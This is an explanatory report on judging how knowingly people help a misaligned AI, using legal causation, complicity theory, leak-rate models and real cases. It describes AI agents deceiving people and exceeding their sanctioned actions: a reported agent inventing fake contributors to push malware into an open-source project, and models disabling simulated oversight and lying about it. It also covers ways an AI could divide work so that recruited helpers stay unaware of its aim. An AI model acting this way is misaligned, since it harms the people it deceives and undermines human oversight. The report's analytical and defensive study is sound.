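# Dupes, Fellow Travelers and Committed Allies: Judging How Knowingly People Help a Misaligned AI

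## The question, the three grades and five test cases

Complicity with a misaligned AI means helping an AI system that acts toward goals its developers or users did not intend and would reject. The help might be a delivery, a password, a vote in a meeting or a kind word in public. A helper is anyone whose acts or deliberate inaction advance what the AI is doing, whatever they know about it. Some helpers have no idea what they are part of. Others have seen enough to worry but have dismissed their worries, and a few may want the AI to win. Courts have long had to sort accomplices this way, and governments tried to do the same with people who had served the Nazis or sympathized with the Soviet Union. Little has been written about people who help AI systems, so most of the method has to come from those older cases.

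### Why a misaligned AI would need people

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. The conflict can be trivial. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. For a criminal example, Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and comes back weeks later to find a working pyramid scheme, staffed by people the agent hired on a freelance site. Neither example requires the system to have feelings or a conscious plan. In this report, an AI's "aim" means the result its actions steadily tend toward.

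A misaligned AI may need people to do things software cannot, such as signing a lease, carrying a box or testifying before a parliament. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists money, human labor and social influence among the things a power-seeking system would find useful, and payment, persuasion and coercion among the ways to get people to work for it. The Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* adds that human allies could rent servers and buy property on the AI's behalf, and that the authorities would have trouble noticing anything wrong because the property would officially belong to a person. Bhatt's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes needs that ordinary, well-behaved agents have too. They use people as sensors, as verifiers and to carry legal liability.

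Nobody knows how long the dependence will last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could run their own mines, power plants and chip factories without human labor. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Lee grants that a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, an AI could in theory run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do as it tells them, though he thinks it would need far more than a few thousand of them and hopes that nobody would put up with it.

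AI agents have already started hiring people. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* page advertises a marketplace where agents can engage people to inspect a storefront or collect a package, and claims more than 787,000 profiles. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analyzed 303 job postings there and traced 99 of them to programmatic channels, meaning that software submitted the job. It also found six classes of abuse, including credential fraud and identity impersonation. The programmatic postings show that software can submit jobs for people to do, but they don't show that an AI was acting on its own account, let alone that it was misaligned, since a person may well have given the order.

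### Three grades of helper

A dupe is a helper who does not understand the aim their help serves. Krook describes an AI agent that breaks a terrorist attack into errands: buying fertilizer, buying a backpack, renting storage space, finding out where a major sporting event will take place, and buying tickets to it. Each errand is legal, and a person who runs only one cannot see the plot.

In politics, a fellow traveler is someone who supports a cause without joining it. Here the term means a helper who explains away an AI's misalignment. A committed ally understands the AI's aim and acts to advance it.

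The dupe and the fellow traveler may both falsely believe that the AI is up to nothing bad, but the fellow traveler had to set aside reasons for doubt to keep believing it.

Law enforcement already uses a scale like this for people who move stolen money. *Money Mules*, a public notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), distinguishes unwitting mules, who think they are helping an employer or a romantic partner, from witting mules, who ignore warning signs or are willfully blind, and complicit mules, who know their role and may recruit others. Witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones. If people who help an AI drift in the same way, the right verdict on a person may change over time, so a judge has to assess how knowingly the person acted on each occasion.

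The two scales don't quite match at the top. A complicit mule may want only the fee and not care about the fraud, while a committed ally wants the AI to get its way. So a person who knows exactly what a misaligned AI is doing, and helps only for the pay, falls outside all three grades. Criminal law draws a similar distinction between knowledge and purpose.

### Harmless or good

People can sympathize with a misaligned AI because they believe its aims are harmless or because they believe its aims are good, and the middle grade tends to include both groups. The first belief is a factual claim, which evidence can refute, while the second is a value judgment that someone can make knowing all the facts. Suppose a man lends an AI a server because he thinks it merely wants to keep running and will hurt nobody. If he is wrong, his mistake is factual. His neighbor lends it an identical server because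 he expects the AI to take power away from humans and approves. The neighbor need not be mistaken about anything, and may already be a committed ally, even if he sounds mild.

People do hold views like the neighbor's. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* mentions people who believe, for various reasons, that highly advanced AI systems are humanity's natural successors. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues more narrowly that if someone is going to seize the world, takeover by an AI might turn out better than takeover by a human with AI at his command, partly because current models are nicer, more patient and more honest than people. Forethought regards AI takeover as a serious risk, and publishing an argument is very different from helping an AI. But the argument is reasoned, and it would be hard to call someone who acted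 on it a dupe.

The line blurs because judgments of value depend on forecasts. Forethought's comparison depends on how future systems will behave, and Forethought concedes that heavier training for economic output could make them less nice. The forecast on Cold Takes is much darker. It describes a world run on whatever goals the AIs happen to have, possibly with no weight on beauty or on preventing suffering. The best a judge can do is probably to imagine correcting the helper's facts. The helper had a "harmless" belief if she would stop on learning what the AI was really going to do, even if she spoke of progress and destiny, but not if she would carry on.

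An essay posted online for April Fools' Day, which its writer called half serious, offers a typology from the AI's side. An AI bent on catastrophe might act alone, manipulate people who would oppose it if they knew its goal, or use willing helpers, whom the essay calls "human traitors". These helpers fall into two overlapping groups. "Rationalists" share the AI's goal, while "believers" are attached to the AI itself as a friend or companion. In the essay's example, an AI uses nuclear blackmail to make humanity manufacture paperclips. The rationalist thinks that endless paperclips and an enforced peace are worth a few million lives. The believer would prefer staples but helps out of attachment to the AI. The essay contains no numbers, as its writer admits, so it can't be used to estimate how many people of either kind to expect.

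Its manipulated people are dupes and its rationalists are committed allies. It has no category for the fellow traveler, who is neither fooled by someone else nor in agreement with the goal. Its most useful addition is the believers, who are hard to grade. A believer who never wondered what the AI was after might be a dupe, or might have deliberately avoided the question. A believer who knows the AI's aim, and helps because the AI has that aim, is acting to advance it and counts as an ally, though the motive is affection for the AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility that people with strong emotional attachments to AI systems will try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons, but stresses that nobody knows how common such motives are.

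*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) uses a looser label, "AI collaborationists", which includes specialists who make a great deal of money by building systems that replace other people's livelihoods. This label is no use for grading because it doesn't depend on what those people knew or wanted.

### Six questions, in order

The judge may be a court, an employer, an investigator or a friend. Whoever it is needs answers to six questions:

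1. What did the person do, or deliberately leave undone, and did it advance what the AI was doing?
2. What did they understand of the AI's aim when they did it?
3. If they did not know, did they suspect, and take care not to find out?
4. How did they justify the help, to themselves or to others?
5. Were they free to refuse?
6. Did they share the purpose?

Contribution comes first because without it there are only opinions to judge. Purpose comes last because it is the hardest of the six to observe and the easiest to imagine. A judge who starts by deciding that someone is a traitor will see ordinary acts, such as a late-night login, as evidence of treason. Freedom also comes before purpose because what people do under threat is poor evidence of what they want. Cold Takes names four ways in which AIs might recruit people: manipulation, deception, threats, and genuine promises of good treatment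 once the AIs are in charge. Four people could rent the same server, each for a different one of these reasons, and the invoices would not show which reason each person had.

How knowingly someone helps affects both how much blame is fair and which defenses work. It is unfair to blame the buyer of the fertilizer as one would blame the planner, and punishing him deters nobody, because the next buyer won't know either. Even so, IC3 warns that money mules can face prison or a fine even if unwitting. Telling people what to look out for helps protect them from being duped, as IC3 does when it advises against any job that involves receiving company funds in a personal account. Information does much less to stop a fellow traveler, who already has it and has found a reason to disregard it. The practical defense against an ally is to limit what any one person can hand over. If everyone mistakes an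 ally for a dupe, they will warn him but leave his access in place.

The grade also affects who can be won back. A dupe who learns the truth can stop immediately and give investigators the messages. A fellow traveler must first admit that he was wrong, perhaps for years, and may have to do so in front of colleagues. A judge who calls him a traitor makes that admission harder.

### Five helpers

These five people are invented. Suppose for the moment that the AI in each case really is misaligned.

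- An AI agent hires a courier through an online marketplace. He collects a sealed package at one address, leaves it at another and gets his fee.
- A volunteer maintains a piece of software that many companies rely on. For weeks, contributors press him to accept a change to the code, and he finally approves it; the contributors do not exist, and an AI wrote all their messages.
- A woman has talked to the same chatbot every day for months. She spreads texts across the internet whose point is to preserve "her" AI, so that it can survive if the company alters it or shuts it down.
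- An engineer at an AI company sees warning signs in a system he works on. He finds an innocent explanation for each of them, and the work goes on.
- An insider at another company gives an AI access that it is not supposed to have. She understands what it will do with the access, and she wants it to win.

### When the helper says the AI is not misaligned

In real cases, we can't assume that the AI is misaligned. The helper may deny it and be right. Experts disagree about what "misaligned" covers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgments of 272 experts. One attributes the harm to "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals." Another says that even a subtask a system set for itself counts as a goal, and one that conflicts with a human goal. A third remark, that a model may be aligned to its user but not to society, is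 harder for a judge to deal with. The woman with the chatbot could say that her AI does exactly what its users want and that only the company objects.

The judge therefore has to separate whether the AI was in fact misaligned, which may come out only years later, from what the evidence showed when the person helped. If the evidence pointed to a harmless system that later proved dangerous, the helper made an honest mistake, and the later discovery doesn't make him guilty. If the evidence pointed to danger and the helper dismissed it, but the system turned out to be fine, he wasn't complicit in any wrong. He still handled the evidence as badly as if the system had been dangerous, and an employer might reasonably take him off the project. In a stranger case, a person helps an AI because she wrongly believes it is hostile. She has an ally's purpose but has done no harm.

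"The evidence" has to mean what reached the helper, or would have reached them with ordinary care, and some of it may have come from the AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. So a helper who asked the AI whether everything was in order, and was reassured, had some evidence that it was, but not much. Expert disagreement also matters. The UK government's paper describes the idea of AI systems actively reducing human control as controversial, so a helper who thought it far-fetched shared that doubt with some experts. This helps defend a general doubt, but it does little for a person who had in front of them a log of this particular system switching off its monitor.

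## What the person contributed when many people each did a little

The courier carried one sealed package, which anyone with a bicycle could have done. If the AI that hired him was running a large scheme, his errand may have been one of hundreds, which makes it hard to say what he contributed.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named this difficulty the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thought that the usual responses, appealing to hierarchy or collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask about each official's causal role and will. An official can dispute her causal role by saying the outcome would have happened anyway, or dispute that she willed it by saying she didn't know.

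Part of the trouble comes from describing the harm too broadly. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that we may find nobody who caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but we may well find the people who skipped the usual safety precautions during drilling. He admits that even after everyone has had their fair share of blame, the disaster can still be bigger than all the shares put together.

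In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2009) say it is too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in principle. Elsewhere they distinguish a responsibility void, in which several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. When responsibility is fragmented, an investigator who looks for a single culprit won't find one.

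Before declaring a responsibility void, a judge should check whether someone is responsible for a narrower part of what happened. Cases involving AI agents can look like voids. Krook describes a "responsibility gap" in which neither the developer nor the user could predict what the agent would do, and the agent is not a legal person. But a user who gave an agent his credit card and didn't check on it for weeks is responsible for at least doing that, even if nobody is responsible for the whole crime.

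### Parfit's harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer works on one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference that any single turn makes, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much as before, but each torturer can truthfully claim that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

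Parfit thinks that each torturer is acting just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days, and he offers two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer makes a thousand people's pain slightly worse, which adds up to a lot of pain. The other is that each torturer acts wrongly as a member of a group that together causes great suffering.

To choose between them, Parfit imagines that only one torturer presses his button, once, on a day when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. Parfit is inclined to think that this is wrong too, but many people disagree, so he prefers to base his argument on what the group does. The later chapter *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* similarly finds that whether someone who inflicts only tiny harms is liable to be killed in the victims' defense can depend on what others are doing.

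Parfit's group principle applies only to people who know what the group's acts will do and believe that enough others will join in, so it does not cover a dupe who lacks that knowledge. Suppose one torturer thinks his button works the corridor lights. He has contributed to the pain as much as the man next to him, but the principle does not imply that he acted wrongly.

### One errand out of 150

A torturer's contribution is small, but an errand-runner's may not be needed at all, which is a different problem. Suppose an AI agent plans to steal $10 million and needs 100 phones, each registered to a different person. In case some people drop out, it hires 150 to each buy, register and mail a phone. Nobody drops out, and all 150 phones are running when the agent steals the money. The theft would still have succeeded if any one of the 150 had dropped out, so it is unclear what each person contributed.

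Under the usual legal test, "but-for" causation, a person caused a harm if it would not have happened without their act. If one runner's phone were taken away, 149 would remain, which is 49 more than the plan needs. By this test, none of the 150 runners caused the theft, even though 51 refusals would have stopped it.

Courts do not accept that kind of result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of two fires that join and burn down a house, when either would have been enough. The law treats both fires as causes. It also imposes liability when there are three or more factors and any two would be enough, and the phone scheme has the same structure on a larger scale. Parfit gives a benign example in which five people stand on a platform to save a hundred trapped miners, when four would be enough. The five save the miners together, although none of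 them individually makes a difference.

The but-for test can count him as a cause if we describe the harm in finer detail, because this exact theft, with 150 phones running, would not have happened without him. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that with enough detail, everything seems to become a cause of everything else.

The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test does better. Under it, an act is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was enough for the harm but would not have been enough without that act. The runner and any 99 of the others have exactly the 100 phones needed for the theft, so that set would not be enough without his. He is therefore a cause of the theft, and so is each of the others. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the test, and *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) reported that most scholars regarded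 it as an improvement on the classic earlier account.

The UK Supreme Court used similar reasoning on a much larger scale in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others* (2021). Insurers argued that businesses would have lost the same money without the COVID-19 cases near their premises, because cases elsewhere would have led the government to impose the same restrictions. The court held that each COVID-19 case that had occurred by the time the government acted was a separate and equally effective cause of the restrictions, even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient by itself. The judges were interpreting insurance policies, so the ruling doesn't settle who is guilty of a crime, but it shows that a contribution can count as a cause even when the others would have been enough without it.

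The NESS test does not count everyone as a cause. If the last 50 phones had still been in the mail when the money disappeared, their buyers would not have helped cause the theft, because it was already complete. The test also excludes bystanders, because a set that is sufficient with them is sufficient without them. Its main weakness is that it gives only a yes-or-no result. The man who mailed one phone and an insider who gave the AI the bank's passwords can both count as causes, and the test does not rank their contributions.

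Expected contribution does give a ranking. It is the chance that the act will change the outcome, multiplied by the size of the harm. The runner's phone changes the outcome only if exactly 99 of the other 149 people deliver. If each of them independently delivers with probability *p*, the chance of that is C(149, 99) × *p*⁹⁹ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, where C(149, 99) is the number of ways to pick 99 people out of 149.

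| Chance that each of the others delivers | Chance that his phone tips the outcome | Expected contribution to the $10 million theft |
|---|---|---|
| Two in three | About 7% | About $690,000 |
| 80% | About 1 in 26,000 | About $385 |
| 90% | About 4 in a quadrillion | Far less than a cent |

These chances describe the plan as it stood when he mailed the phone. Once all 150 have arrived, the chance that his tipped the outcome is zero, which is the same result the but-for test gives. The judge should also base the chances on the best evidence about the plan, not on what the runner believed, which belongs to the next question.

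Parfit warns against treating a small chance as zero when the stakes are high or many people take the same chance. He cites an estimate that a vote in a large, closely contested US state has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. But the result affects about two hundred million Americans (his 1984 figure), so the expected benefit can easily outweigh the burden of voting. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment handles supposedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's own framework does.

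Expected contribution is a poor way to divide blame, though. In the first row of the table, the 150 contributions add up to more than $100 million, ten times the amount stolen. In the second row, they add up to less than $58,000. An AI could shrink everyone's contribution further by hiring more spare people, which would also make the theft more certain. Expected contribution is useful to someone deciding whether to mail a phone, and it helps a judge see whose refusal could have mattered. The NESS test is a better guide to whether the runner contributed at all, and by that test the runner did.

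Inaction is harder to judge. Suppose that shutting down an AI takes two keys, and both keyholders deliberately stay home. If only one had stayed away, the shutdown would still have failed, so neither absence was necessary. The case looks just like the two fires, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts mostly impose no liability when either of two omissions would have been enough, even if both people had a legal duty to act. An employer need not copy the courts. Each keyholder's absence was enough to block the shutdown, and it would be odd to excuse each of them because the other stayed home too.

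### Taking part without making a difference

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks accountability need not depend on making a difference. In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, Kutz (2010) observes that people bring about the most important harms of contemporary life together, and that individuals rarely make a difference to them. Pauer-Studer (2018) sets out and criticizes his Complicity Principle in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. Under this principle, I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate in their wrong, whatever difference I make. The principle relies on a "participatory intention", an intention to do one's part in something a group is doing. For example, when one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, each can say "we had a picnic".

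In Kutz's example of the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, a member of the bomber force might correctly say that the same number of people would have died without him. Levine argues in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that the airman still has a connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks, and that something is morally wrong with him if he says he doesn't care what happened because he had no effect on the death toll.

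The legal philosopher John Gardner disagrees with Kutz about causation. He holds that accomplices do make a difference, through what the principal does. This fits an insider who gives an AI access it could not get otherwise. It is harder to see how one phone in 150 changed anything the AI did.

Kutz's account has trouble with someone who does not know that there is a project. The courier who thinks the package is a birthday present intends only to deliver it and collect his fee. He has not joined a plot, just as a taxi driver does not join a robbery by dropping a stranger at the bank. Kutz does try to limit this defense. He describes an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also puts them in land mines, and a pacifist, Miriam, who researches a probable weapons technology in a lab funded by the Defense Department. Miriam says that she only works in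 the lab, but Kutz replies that her work there makes no sense apart from the larger project.

Pauer-Studer objects that this depends too much on psychology, since some people can easily keep their work and its uses apart in their minds. She would ask whether a person's description of the job is coherent, given what the institution does. The courier differs from Miriam on either test. "I deliver packages for money" is a complete and coherent account of what he was doing, unless something about the errand looked odd.

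Kutz's account is also harder to apply when the planner is an AI, because it builds collective action out of the participants' overlapping intentions. The 150 phone buyers have never heard of one another, and whether the AI has intentions in his sense is an open question, so they may not belong to any group that acts together. Someone who knew the plan and mailed a phone to advance it would still be choosing to take part in a wrong, but buyers who knew nothing would have contributed without participating. Judging them therefore depends mostly on what they understood. How far a large contribution can make up for a weak commitment to the aim is a separate question.

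### When nobody is plotting

The cases so far have involved a person or an AI with a plan, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control of their future without one. They start from the fact that economies, cultures and states need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even institutions with little concern for human welfare have reasons to keep people reasonably well off. Those reasons weaken if AI takes over more of these roles. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. This process requires only "individuals and institutions following their local incentives".

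These systems might check one another, with a government taxing AI profits to support the people who lost their jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues answer that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Their argument is a forecast with a plausible mechanism, but when they wrote, the central change it predicts had not appeared in labor's share of US output, one of the obvious places to look. By their own figures, that share had stayed near 60% for over a century.

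If they are right, the word "helper" may not fit many of the people who contribute. A bookkeeper who lets software close the monthly accounts because everyone else in the trade does is like the fishermen in another of Parfit's examples, who each take a few more fish than they should and end up with an empty lake. But a helper, as defined earlier, advances what a misaligned AI is doing, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can happen while every AI system follows its instructions. There may be no misaligned AI for her to help. If she still counted as a helper, so would nearly everyone with a job, and the word would be too broad to be useful.

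It is still useful for narrower events. Suppose a lobbyist persuades a legislature to drop a rule requiring human review of certain AI decisions, and a misaligned system later exploits the gap. His lobbying helped the system, and perhaps nobody else could have got the rule dropped. If he had no idea that this might happen, he was a dupe, but he contributed far more than the bookkeeper did.

To deal with the slow drift, Thompson would appoint particular people to watch over an organization's structure and hold them responsible if they fail to act, which is more practical than looking for culprits afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues propose things these people could watch, including how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. An overseer who saw those numbers rising and said nothing could not excuse herself as one of millions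 who each did a little, because it was her job to watch the numbers.

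## Why most people who help a misaligned AI would not know it

A courier does not expect to hear why a package has to cross town, so an AI that hires him has nothing to explain. The argument that most helpers would be dupes starts from jobs like his:

1. Much of what an AI would need from people looks like ordinary work, which people do for pay without asking what it is for.
2. Anyone who learns the aim can report it.
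3. People who don't know the aim are cheap to hire and easy to replace.
4. A planner can divide the work so that no part of it reveals the whole.

If all of this is true, an AI whose plan needs many people does best to tell almost none of them about the plan. They may not know about it even if the AI isn't trying to hide anything. If the AI wants a photograph of a storefront, it will get the same photograph whether or not it gives a reason.

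Krook compares the arrangement to a heist film in which only the mastermind knows the whole plan. But people who don't know what their work is for make mistakes that an informed person would avoid. In the scheme with 150 phones, for example, every phone needs a different registered owner. A buyer who doesn't know this might register his in his wife's name, unaware that she has already mailed one of her own. An AI can tolerate such mistakes if it can hire spare people, but not if only one person can do the job.

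### How the risk grows with each person told

Suppose each person who knows the aim has a 2% chance of reporting it, and each decides independently. The chance that *n* people all keep quiet is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The chance of exposure is about 10% with five knowing helpers and about 64% with fifty. If the AI told all 150 phone buyers, it would rise to about 95%. Helpers who don't know the aim can't report it, so they don't count toward *n*.

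The 2% is an invented figure, and real people do not decide independently. Fifty members of one devoted group might all stay loyal or all turn against the AI together. If they always act as one, the chance of exposure is 2%, the same as for a single person. Weaker links between helpers can also lower the chance of exposure. Suppose the AI is equally likely to have found fifty people who would never talk or fifty who each have a 4% chance of talking. The average is still 2%, but the chance of exposure falls from 64% to about 44%. On the other hand, helpers who know one another can compare notes, and one of them may then go to the police over doubts that each would otherwise have kept private. An AI can prevent that by keeping its helpers apart.

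Real leaks give some idea of the rate. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated it from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis, and bad forensic science at the FBI. He assumed that leaks are independent, that one leak is enough to expose a secret, and that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. The resulting leak rates range from about 4 to 250 in a million per person per year. If *N* people know a secret and each leaks at rate *p*, the expected number of leaks per year in his model is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the chance of exposure within *t* years is 1 − e^(−φ*t*).

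| People who know the aim | Exposure if each has a 2% chance of reporting | Exposure within a year at the highest leak rate | Exposure within a year at the lowest leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 50 | 64% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 150 | 95% | 3.5% | 0.06% |

By these rates, an AI could tell fifty people its aim and probably keep it secret for years, which weakens the case for keeping helpers ignorant. But Grimes chose numbers that favor the conspirators. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing, and if only 300 knew, the rate per person would be about a hundred times higher. The people he counted were also government staff with careers to protect, while a stranger whom an AI recruits online may have little to lose by talking. On the other hand, Grimes could use only secrets that came out, and including those that stayed hidden would lower the rate.

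His original formula was wrong for conspiracies whose membership changes, because it applied the leak rate at the end of the period to the whole period. As members died, the chance that the secret had already come out seemed to fall. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, likened this to dead patients coming back to life. Another reader there objected that three cases, one with a leak rate over fifty times the others, cannot support a general figure. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the formula by adding up the risk over time, giving 1 − e^(−∫φ d*t*). The version for a constant number of people, which the table uses, did not change. The objection about the three cases still applies, so the table is better for comparing group sizes than for predicting when a particular plan will leak.

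When secrets last, Grimes suspects it is more because few people know them than because those people are discreet. At least one person in a human conspiracy knows about it, but if the planner is an AI, hundreds of people might work on the plan without anyone knowing about it. Those people could still notice something odd, and so could outsiders, whom his model leaves out.

### What a hired worker can see

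The RentAHuman marketplace illustrates how little a worker may learn about a job. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded the 303 postings publicly visible on February 20, 2026, about two weeks after the site's launch. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the median number of applications per posting was 29. Workers seem to have been plentiful, but the people or programs that posted the jobs had filled hardly any of the places.

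Two coders, working separately, decided whether each posting raised a security concern and then sorted the worrying ones into classes of abuse. They disagreed about 24 postings at the first step and settled these by discussion. Their agreement was high at both steps. Kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86 for the first step and 0.81 for the second.

| Class of abuse | Postings | Example of the work |
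|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following an account, alongside hundreds of others |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a particular link |
| Identity impersonation | 4 | Attending job interviews under someone else's profile |
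| Getting around login checks | 1 | Helping with one-time passcodes |

These add up to 35, but Mehta and Deshkumar counted 51 abusive postings when they tested ways to screen for them, so the share of abusive jobs is between 12% and 17%.

A man who attends interviews as someone else knows that he is deceiving an employer, even if he has no idea who hired him, but the person who phones the library sees nothing wrong. The coders also found some jobs hard to judge. In one posting, which Krook quotes, an AI agent asks someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at a door in Barcelona at exactly 7:30 in the evening. The coders marked this as a security concern. It may have been a stunt, or someone may have been testing whether an agent could send a stranger to a given door at a given minute. A worker who saw only that posting would have had even less information than the coders.

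At least 99 of the 303 postings (32.7%) came from software, and the true number may be higher because a program can also operate the ordinary website. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. Yet the site's data labeled the poster "human" on 300 of the postings, including all 99 from software. Display names did not help either, because one account used three.

A human user may well be directing the agent. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site for fraud, but only hints of agents going beyond their instructions. One such hint was an account named after a coding assistant that hired people for software tasks, possibly without the programmer's knowledge. Either way, thousands of people applied for jobs without a reliable way to tell who wanted the work or why.

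### The agent that invented its supporters

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive a real person into helping it. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

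In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent wrongly believed that the project would give it a way into the test network. The agent needed approval from the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

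The agent invented a stranger who offered the maintainer what looked like a routine fix. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, then publicly warned that the change contained malware. The stranger denied this, and a second user the agent had invented, supposedly an engineer in Germany, agreed that the code was clean and pressed the maintainer to accept it. Reuters (2026) pieced together the exchange from archived messages. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, which includes a plan to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that it would look independent.

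Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He also thought his opponent was human "because it was clearly lying to me". He checked the code again, with help from Anthropic's Claude chatbot, and stood by his warning. The maintainer refused the change on security grounds. A maintainer who had trusted the two accounts would have been a dupe, since nothing in the conversation showed that an AI was behind it or what its goal was.

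Maintainers sometimes accept code without knowing that an AI wrote it. In *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, Apostol describes an agent, "Kai Gritun", that got its changes into major projects without disclosing that it was an AI. The agent was advertising for paid work, and Apostol describes it as building a reputation, which is very different from planting malware.

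AISI asks people to interpret the July incident with caution. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the conditions were unlike those in which the public uses these models. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible to complete legitimately, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI found no real-world harm, cannot estimate how likely such behavior is elsewhere, and doesn't know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

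Experts interpret the incident differently. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasizes the role of the people who set up the test: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing useful routes that nobody authorized. Mitchell's interpretation makes it harder to call the system misaligned, but the maintainer would have been just as ignorant. The incident is also a weak precedent, because earlier documented cases of AI deception in testing had targeted automated graders, not people, according to AISI's account in The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

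### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

Human planners may already have used unknowing helpers for an assassination. In February 2017, at Kuala Lumpur's airport, Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and he soon died. The women said they thought they were taking part in a harmless prank for a TV show, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Last defendant charged in airport killing of Kim Jong Un’s brother is released* (2019). Prosecutors charged them with murdering Kim together with four North Koreans, who had left the country.

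No court decided what the women had known. In March 2019 prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah "after diplomatic pressure", according to the Oman Observer's *Vietnamese woman in Kim Jong Nam murder case freed*. They then dropped the murder charge against Huong, who pleaded guilty to causing injury and was released that May. Murder under Malaysian law requires an intent to kill, according to the Associated Press's *Vietnamese woman accused in Kim Jong Nam’s killing is released*, so Huong's plea to the lesser charge did not concede that she meant to kill him. The decision to drop the charge against Aisyah under diplomatic pressure does not prove that she was innocent, either.

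The physical evidence was ambiguous. Radio Free Asia's *Vietnamese Defendant in Kim Jong Nam Murder Leaves Malaysia after Release* mentions security footage of the women approaching Kim and then heading to separate restrooms. Each woman would have wanted to wash her hands whether she knew she had handled poison or thought she was playing a prank.

If the women told the truth, the planners used only a cover story to get them to carry out the killing itself, not just errands. The law calls someone used this way an innocent agent. Several men who knew the plan still had to recruit and direct the women. An AI might do the recruiting and directing itself, leaving no person who could confess to it.

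### Helpers who would have to know

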